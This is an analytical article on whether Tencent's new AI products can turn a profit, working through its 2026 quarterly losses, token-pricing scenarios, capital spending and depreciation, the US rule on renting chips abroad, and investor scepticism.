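Tencent publishes the most useful figures on whether AI revenue can become profit. Since the first quarter of 2026, it has reported operating profit both with and without its new AI products, a split that CIW's *Hy3 tops OpenRouter as Tencent’s AI architecture starts to deliver* (2026) describes as a first for the company. In the third quarter, these products reduced operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion). WorkBuddy's annualised revenue of $500 million, based on one week in November, equals only about 0.84 billion yuan a quarter.

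### Tencent's growing AI losses

Tencent's third-quarter announcement gives an operating profit of 68.1 billion yuan, or 83.3 billion without the new AI products, a difference of 15.2 billion. Both profit figures are adjusted to exclude share-based pay and a few other items.

The first-quarter figures below are from Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures are from the results it published in August (Tencent, 2026).

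| Billion yuan | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit without new AI products | 84.4 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| Operating profit | 75.6 | 75.6 | 68.1 |
| **Loss on new AI products** | **8.8** | **10.5** | **15.2** |
| Loss as a share of Tencent's revenue | 4.5% | 5.1% | 7.3% |

The losses total 34.5 billion yuan over nine months and cover more than WorkBuddy. In all three quarters the group also included the Yuanbao chatbot, the CodeBuddy coding tool and Hy, Tencent's own family of language models.

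The rest of the group changed once, in the second quarter, when Tencent listed Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat, instead of QClaw, an agent whose team later joined the WorkBuddy department. The figures of 8.8 and 10.5 billion are therefore not quite like-for-like, and the 1.7 billion difference is small enough for the substitution to matter. The products named did not change during the much bigger rise to 15.2 billion.

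Tencent's older businesses also earned less in the third quarter than in the second. They account for 2.8 billion yuan of the roughly 7.5 billion yuan fall in operating profit, and the new AI products account for the other 4.7 billion.

### Most of the loss is research

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing a service, which for an AI product is mostly computing. According to 卫夕指北, Tencent's gross profit in the third quarter was 115.9 billion yuan, and would have been 118.0 billion without the new AI products. The new AI products therefore made a gross loss of only about 2.1 billion yuan.

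The other 13.1 billion went to costs such as research, marketing and administration, and research was probably by far the largest of these. Tencent's research and development spending rose 42% from a year earlier to 32.4 billion yuan, an increase of nearly 10 billion. Its administrative costs excluding research rose only 2%.

This is fairly good news for WorkBuddy. If computing were causing most of the losses, every new user might add to them. Research costs much the same whether a model has one million users or 100 million, so it becomes easier to pay for as sales grow.

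But sales would have to grow enormously to cover the 15.2 billion loss. The next table shows how much extra revenue that would take if Tencent's other AI costs stayed at their third-quarter level. Tencent hasn't published WorkBuddy's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, so the table uses three possible values.

| Gross margin on extra sales | Extra revenue needed per quarter | Multiple of WorkBuddy's November rate |
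|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50.7 billion yuan | 60 |
| 50% | 30.4 billion yuan | 36 |
| 70% | 21.7 billion yuan | 26 |

To cover the loss at a 30% margin, WorkBuddy would need more revenue than Tencent's games business in China, which brought in 47.6 billion yuan in the quarter. Lau told investors that successful AI products often grow tenfold, 广州日报 reports. Tenfold growth from November's rate would add about 7.5 billion yuan in revenue a quarter, which at a 50% margin would cover one-fourth of the loss.

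WorkBuddy shouldn't be expected to cover the whole loss, because Tencent also uses Hy in many other products and sells access to it through its cloud business, and Xiaowei may eventually earn fees from merchants. Tencent could also reduce the loss by cutting costs, as it has done with Yuanbao. Still, the loss rose by 4.7 billion yuan in the quarter when WorkBuddy's revenue grew more than fivefold, so Tencent added much more in research costs than in revenue from customers.

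WorkBuddy's early customers at least seemed to stay. CIW's account of the first-quarter results gives a retention rate above 80% among paying users. But WorkBuddy had been on sale for only about two months when Tencent published those results, so it was too early to tell whether people would still be paying after a year.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

In November the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported that Alibaba's adjusted earnings had risen 92% from a year earlier, while Tencent's adjusted operating profit fell 6%. Alibaba's figure covers all its businesses, including shopping, so it shows that the company as a whole could earn more while spending heavily on AI, but not that AI was profitable.

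Ending the chatbot giveaways probably helps Alibaba's profit more than selling office agents does, at least for now. The cut to Qwen's growth budget would save about 7.5 billion yuan a quarter if spread evenly over the year. The whole AI Labs and Applications group, which includes Qwen Office, had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, before costs.

ByteDance is a private company, and the evidence about its AI profits is incomplete. Feishu was still losing money as its revenue doubled. Doubao's free answers cost perhaps 4.5 billion yuan a quarter, using the middle estimate from earlier, while ByteDance's large-model business had revenue of about 6.8 billion yuan a quarter at July's rate. But that revenue also has to cover running the models customers pay for, training new ones and employing a sales force, so these numbers don't show whether ByteDance makes or loses money on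 AI overall.

### The price war

In the same week that Alibaba opened Qwen Office to the public, Semafor warned that a price war could reduce the companies' margins. Alibaba had released a powerful open-weight model that was cheaper than the leading American ones, and DeepSeek had launched a heavily discounted product. Open-weight models push prices down more than most models do, because any cloud company can run them and charge less.

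Tencent joined in on 16 November with Hy4 Flash, priced at one-twentieth of the full Hy4. IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) uses the same fraction for the cost of completing a task in Tencent's internal tests, rather than for the price. Flash is cheap partly because it uses only 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters to produce each token, which takes much less computing than using all of them.

A lower price can raise or reduce profit, depending on how costs and use change. A hypothetical company that sells one trillion tokens a month at 1 yuan per million, with computing costs of 0.60 yuan per million, would have 400,000 yuan a month left after computing costs.

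| | Price per million tokens | Computing cost per million | Tokens sold | Monthly gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 1.00 yuan | 0.60 yuan | 1 trillion | 400,000 yuan |
| Same model, use triples | 0.50 yuan | 0.60 yuan | 3 trillion | −300,000 yuan |
| Cheaper model, use doubles | 0.50 yuan | 0.20 yuan | 2 trillion | 600,000 yuan |
| Cheaper model, use stays the same | 0.50 yuan | 0.20 yuan | 1 trillion | 300,000 yuan |

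If the company halves its price without reducing its costs, it loses money on every token, and more customers make the loss bigger. If it halves the price but uses a model that is cheaper to run, it makes a gross profit of 0.30 yuan per million tokens, down from 0.40. Use must then rise by at least a third for total gross profit to recover. That is less likely if competitors cut their prices too, because customers have no reason to switch.

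Flash needs a much larger increase in token use because its price is lower. If Tencent's price and computing cost per token both fall to one-twentieth, its gross profit per token does too, so customers have to use 20 times as many tokens for Tencent to earn the same gross profit. Tencent could process those tokens with roughly the same number of chips, so the main uncertainty is whether customers have that much more work for an agent.

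On its first day in WorkBuddy, Flash received ten times as many calls as the Hy4 preview had. IT168 puts the cost of a task on Flash at one-thirteenth of the preview's. If Tencent's prices follow the same ratio, Flash would have needed 13 times as much use as the preview to bring in as much money, so the first-day increase was encouraging but not quite enough.

Agents also use far more tokens than chatbots did, which supports the case for cutting prices. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, says in The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) that a typical chatbot exchange once involved a few hundred Chinese characters. The average grew to about 10,000 tokens with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to more than 50,000 in 2026. If the price per token falls by 80% and each job uses five times as many tokens,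 the customer's bill stays the same.

Alibaba Cloud's token revenue grew more than 15-fold in roughly the first half of 2026, so cheaper models hadn't stopped sales from growing. But revenue can grow quickly even when a company loses money on each token.

A price war over model access can help companies that sell office agents. A company that charges 198 yuan a month per seat benefits when tokens get cheaper, as long as it can keep that price. If an average seat uses 100 yuan of computing a month and that cost halves, gross profit per seat rises from 98 to 148 yuan. Tencent also buys access to other companies' models for WorkBuddy, so cheaper models from DeepSeek can reduce its costs. ByteDance and Alibaba have more to lose from a price war because they earn more from selling model access.

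The price per seat may fall. All three companies charged the same 198 yuan, and a customer could ask each to undercut the others. Alibaba was already selling individuals a monthly pass for 28 yuan.

### Prices rose where computing was scarce

Some prices in China's AI industry were rising. The Business Times, which carried a Caixin report in July, describes sellers as torn between higher prices, which protect margins and ration scarce computing power, and lower prices, which attract customers and help keep them. Prices of some memory chips had more than doubled since August 2025, and manufacturers had already sold most of the coming year's supply.

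Tencent's cloud business benefited from better pricing for a while. In the first and second quarters, Tencent credited part of its cloud growth to a "more favourable pricing environment". In November it gave only demand for AI and expansion abroad as the main reasons.

In August, Tencent's managers said they could resell the computing power they had paid for in advance at a gain of more than 30%, but that they wouldn't do so. By November they were renting some of it out. 卫夕指北 suggests they did this because investors were impatient to see revenue and more efficient models had left Tencent with computing power to spare.

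The change raised cloud revenue growth from 21% year over year in the second quarter to 35% in the third. Revenue from renting out chips rose more than 30% in a single quarter, and revenue from selling model access more than tripled.

Very little of this growth became gross profit. Revenue at the division that includes Tencent's cloud, payments and lending businesses rose by 3.4 billion yuan from the second quarter to the third, but its gross profit hardly changed, at about 31.6 billion, so its gross margin fell from 52% to 50%. Tencent doesn't give a separate margin for the cloud, so payments or lending may have contributed to the fall. Even so, these figures are the clearest sign in Tencent's accounts that AI revenue can grow quickly without adding much profit.

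### Costs that have not yet reached the profit figures

Tencent's capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Very little of this reduced that quarter's profit, because accounting rules spread a server's cost over the years the company expects to use it, as a yearly charge called depreciation.

Tencent spent 166 billion yuan on capital investment from January to September 2026. If everything it bought lasted five years, this would add about 8.3 billion yuan to depreciation each quarter. But quarterly depreciation on property and equipment rose by only about 4 billion yuan between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so perhaps half of the increase had yet to affect profit. This is a rough estimate, since buildings last longer than five years and some older equipment drops out of the accounts.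 Still, Tencent's quarterly depreciation will almost certainly keep rising for a while, even if it buys nothing more.

Tencent has also prepaid other companies for computing power. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was −69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, mainly because of these prepayments. Without them it would have been +16.9 billion, so they must have totaled about 86 billion. The same calculation gives prepayments of about 51 billion for the second quarter. Tencent will presumably record the cost as it uses the computing power.

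To pay for all this, Tencent used up its spare cash and borrowed more. It went from having 146.9 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of March to having 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash at the end of September. 卫夕指北 reasonably says that this isn't dangerous, because Tencent also owns shares in other companies worth about 900 billion yuan. But the spending leaves less money for shareholders. Tencent spent about HK$7 billion buying back shares in the third quarter, down from HK$16.9 billion in the second.

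Advertising is a much smaller expense. 晚点LatePost reports that ByteDance and Alibaba plan to spend about the same amount promoting their office agents over half a year, and that the three companies together plan to spend more than 1 billion yuan. Tencent loses about that much on its new AI products in a week.

The advertising looks more expensive compared with sales of the agents. At November's rates, WorkBuddy and Doubao Work would together bring in about 2.7 billion yuan in half a year. A company that buys 100 seats pays less than 20,000 yuan a month, so it would take about 8,400 such customers, each paying for six months, to match the 1 billion yuan of advertising in revenue.

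### The US rule on renting chips abroad

On 16 November, two days before Tencent's results, the US Commerce Department began requiring data centres outside China to have a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of advanced computing power. Chinese companies had been training models in these data centres because earlier US rules kept the best chips out of China.

Lau told investors that the rule set everyone in China back, and that Tencent's next model might take longer to release. Tencent had been releasing a major version of Hy about every two months. Investors had hoped to see the next one around the end of the year, but 卫夕指北 expects it to be late.

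Tencent says the rule doesn't affect the services it already sells. Training a leading model requires many advanced chips working together, but running a finished model is less demanding, especially if the model is small. Yicai (第一财经) reports that James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, had seen no harm to the cloud business, and that Chinese chips could already run efficient models such as Flash well. Alibaba, however, lowered its forecast for cloud growth because of the rule.

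In the short term, the rule may even improve Tencent's cash flow. Mitchell said that Tencent was withdrawing from some of the contracts it had paid for in advance and might get some of the money back.

A delay in training could hurt profit later. If Hy falls behind competitors' models, WorkBuddy's users may choose those instead, and Tencent will have to share more of its revenue with their developers. The damage would be smaller if the rule slowed Chinese competitors equally, because customers would have no better Chinese model to switch to. In Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), Lau accepts that US restrictions will slow AI down but expects Chinese suppliers to catch up.

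### Lau's comparison with building factories

Lau compares Tencent's spending to building factories. A new factory costs a lot before it sells anything, but can then make products for years. In the same way, Tencent can use its data centres to train one model after another and to produce tokens for customers. Lau expects Tencent's finances to improve noticeably from 2028, for three reasons:

- **Less building:** Tencent will have finished most of its construction. Mitchell expects quarterly cash spending on equipment to stay near its peak through 2027 and then fall.
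- **Cheaper equipment:** Prices are high in 2026 and 2027, and Lau expects similar equipment to cost much less in 2028.
- **More efficient computing:** The same chips can do several times as much training, or produce several times as many tokens, as software and models improve.

In March, Tencent's managers pointed to Tencent Cloud as an earlier business that lost money before it became profitable, according to Longport (2026). They also said they planned to at least double investment in Hy and the new AI products in 2026. So the rising losses were largely a choice, and don't show that the products fell short of Tencent's expectations.

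The comparison with building a factory fits computing equipment well but research less well. Most of the third-quarter loss came from costs deducted after gross profit. A company can't build a leading model once and sell it for ten years, and Tencent released Hy4 only about four months after Hy3. If Tencent has to keep replacing its models to hold on to customers, research will be more like a permanent running cost than the cost of building a factory.

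Cheaper equipment may also help Tencent's competitors more than Tencent. A company that builds in 2028 could get the same capacity for less, while Tencent would still be depreciating servers it bought at the 2026 price. Tencent is betting that the customers it wins by building early will be worth the extra cost.

Greater efficiency won't necessarily raise profit either. If the same chips produce four times as many tokens in 2028 and the price per token falls by half, revenue from those chips doubles. If the price falls by three-quarters, revenue stays the same and customers get all the benefit. Every Chinese cloud company is trying to become more efficient, so competition will probably pass much of the gain on to customers. Lau's forecast therefore depends on people finding enough valuable work for agents that demand keeps prices from falling as fast as costs.

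### Why investors were doubtful

Tencent's market value had fallen 37% in 2026 by the close on 18 November, to HK$3.39 trillion, according to 乐天, who says a major reason was the amount Tencent was spending on AI. The company published its third-quarter results after the market closed, so the fall came before investors could react to the 15.2 billion yuan loss or to WorkBuddy's first revenue figure.

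The results gave sceptics more evidence. Revenue was 207.3 billion yuan, below the 210.2 billion analysts had expected. In *腾讯：利润罕见 “倒车”，AI 这笔学费要交到几时？*, 海豚研究 (2026) described the quarter as spending more and earning less, and noted that profit had fallen from a year earlier for the first time in four years.

Tencent's value fell 37%, or about 1.7 trillion yuan, which is nearly 50 times what its new AI products had lost in nine months. Investors must have been worried about more than those losses. They may have expected AI spending to stay high for years, or AI to weaken Tencent's older businesses. Its advertising gross margin, for example, fell from 57% to 52% in one quarter, partly because of AI costs that are not included in the 15.2 billion.

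Shares in other Chinese tech companies had also fallen sharply over the summer. Semafor blamed weak financial results. It also quoted a comment from The Wire China, a news magazine, that even an industry with the world's best technology may be a bad one to invest in. The comment fits the price war, because if several companies offer very good models at very low prices, their customers may receive most of the benefit.

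The gap between Tencent's operating profit with and without its new AI products will be a better test of whether Lau is right than Tencent's share price or capital spending, provided that the company keeps publishing the gap and doesn't change the list of products again. A low share price doesn't prove Lau wrong, since a company building for 2028 will look expensive in 2026 whether or not the plan works. Lower capital spending in 2028 would improve Tencent's cash flow even if nobody wanted the tokens its servers produced.
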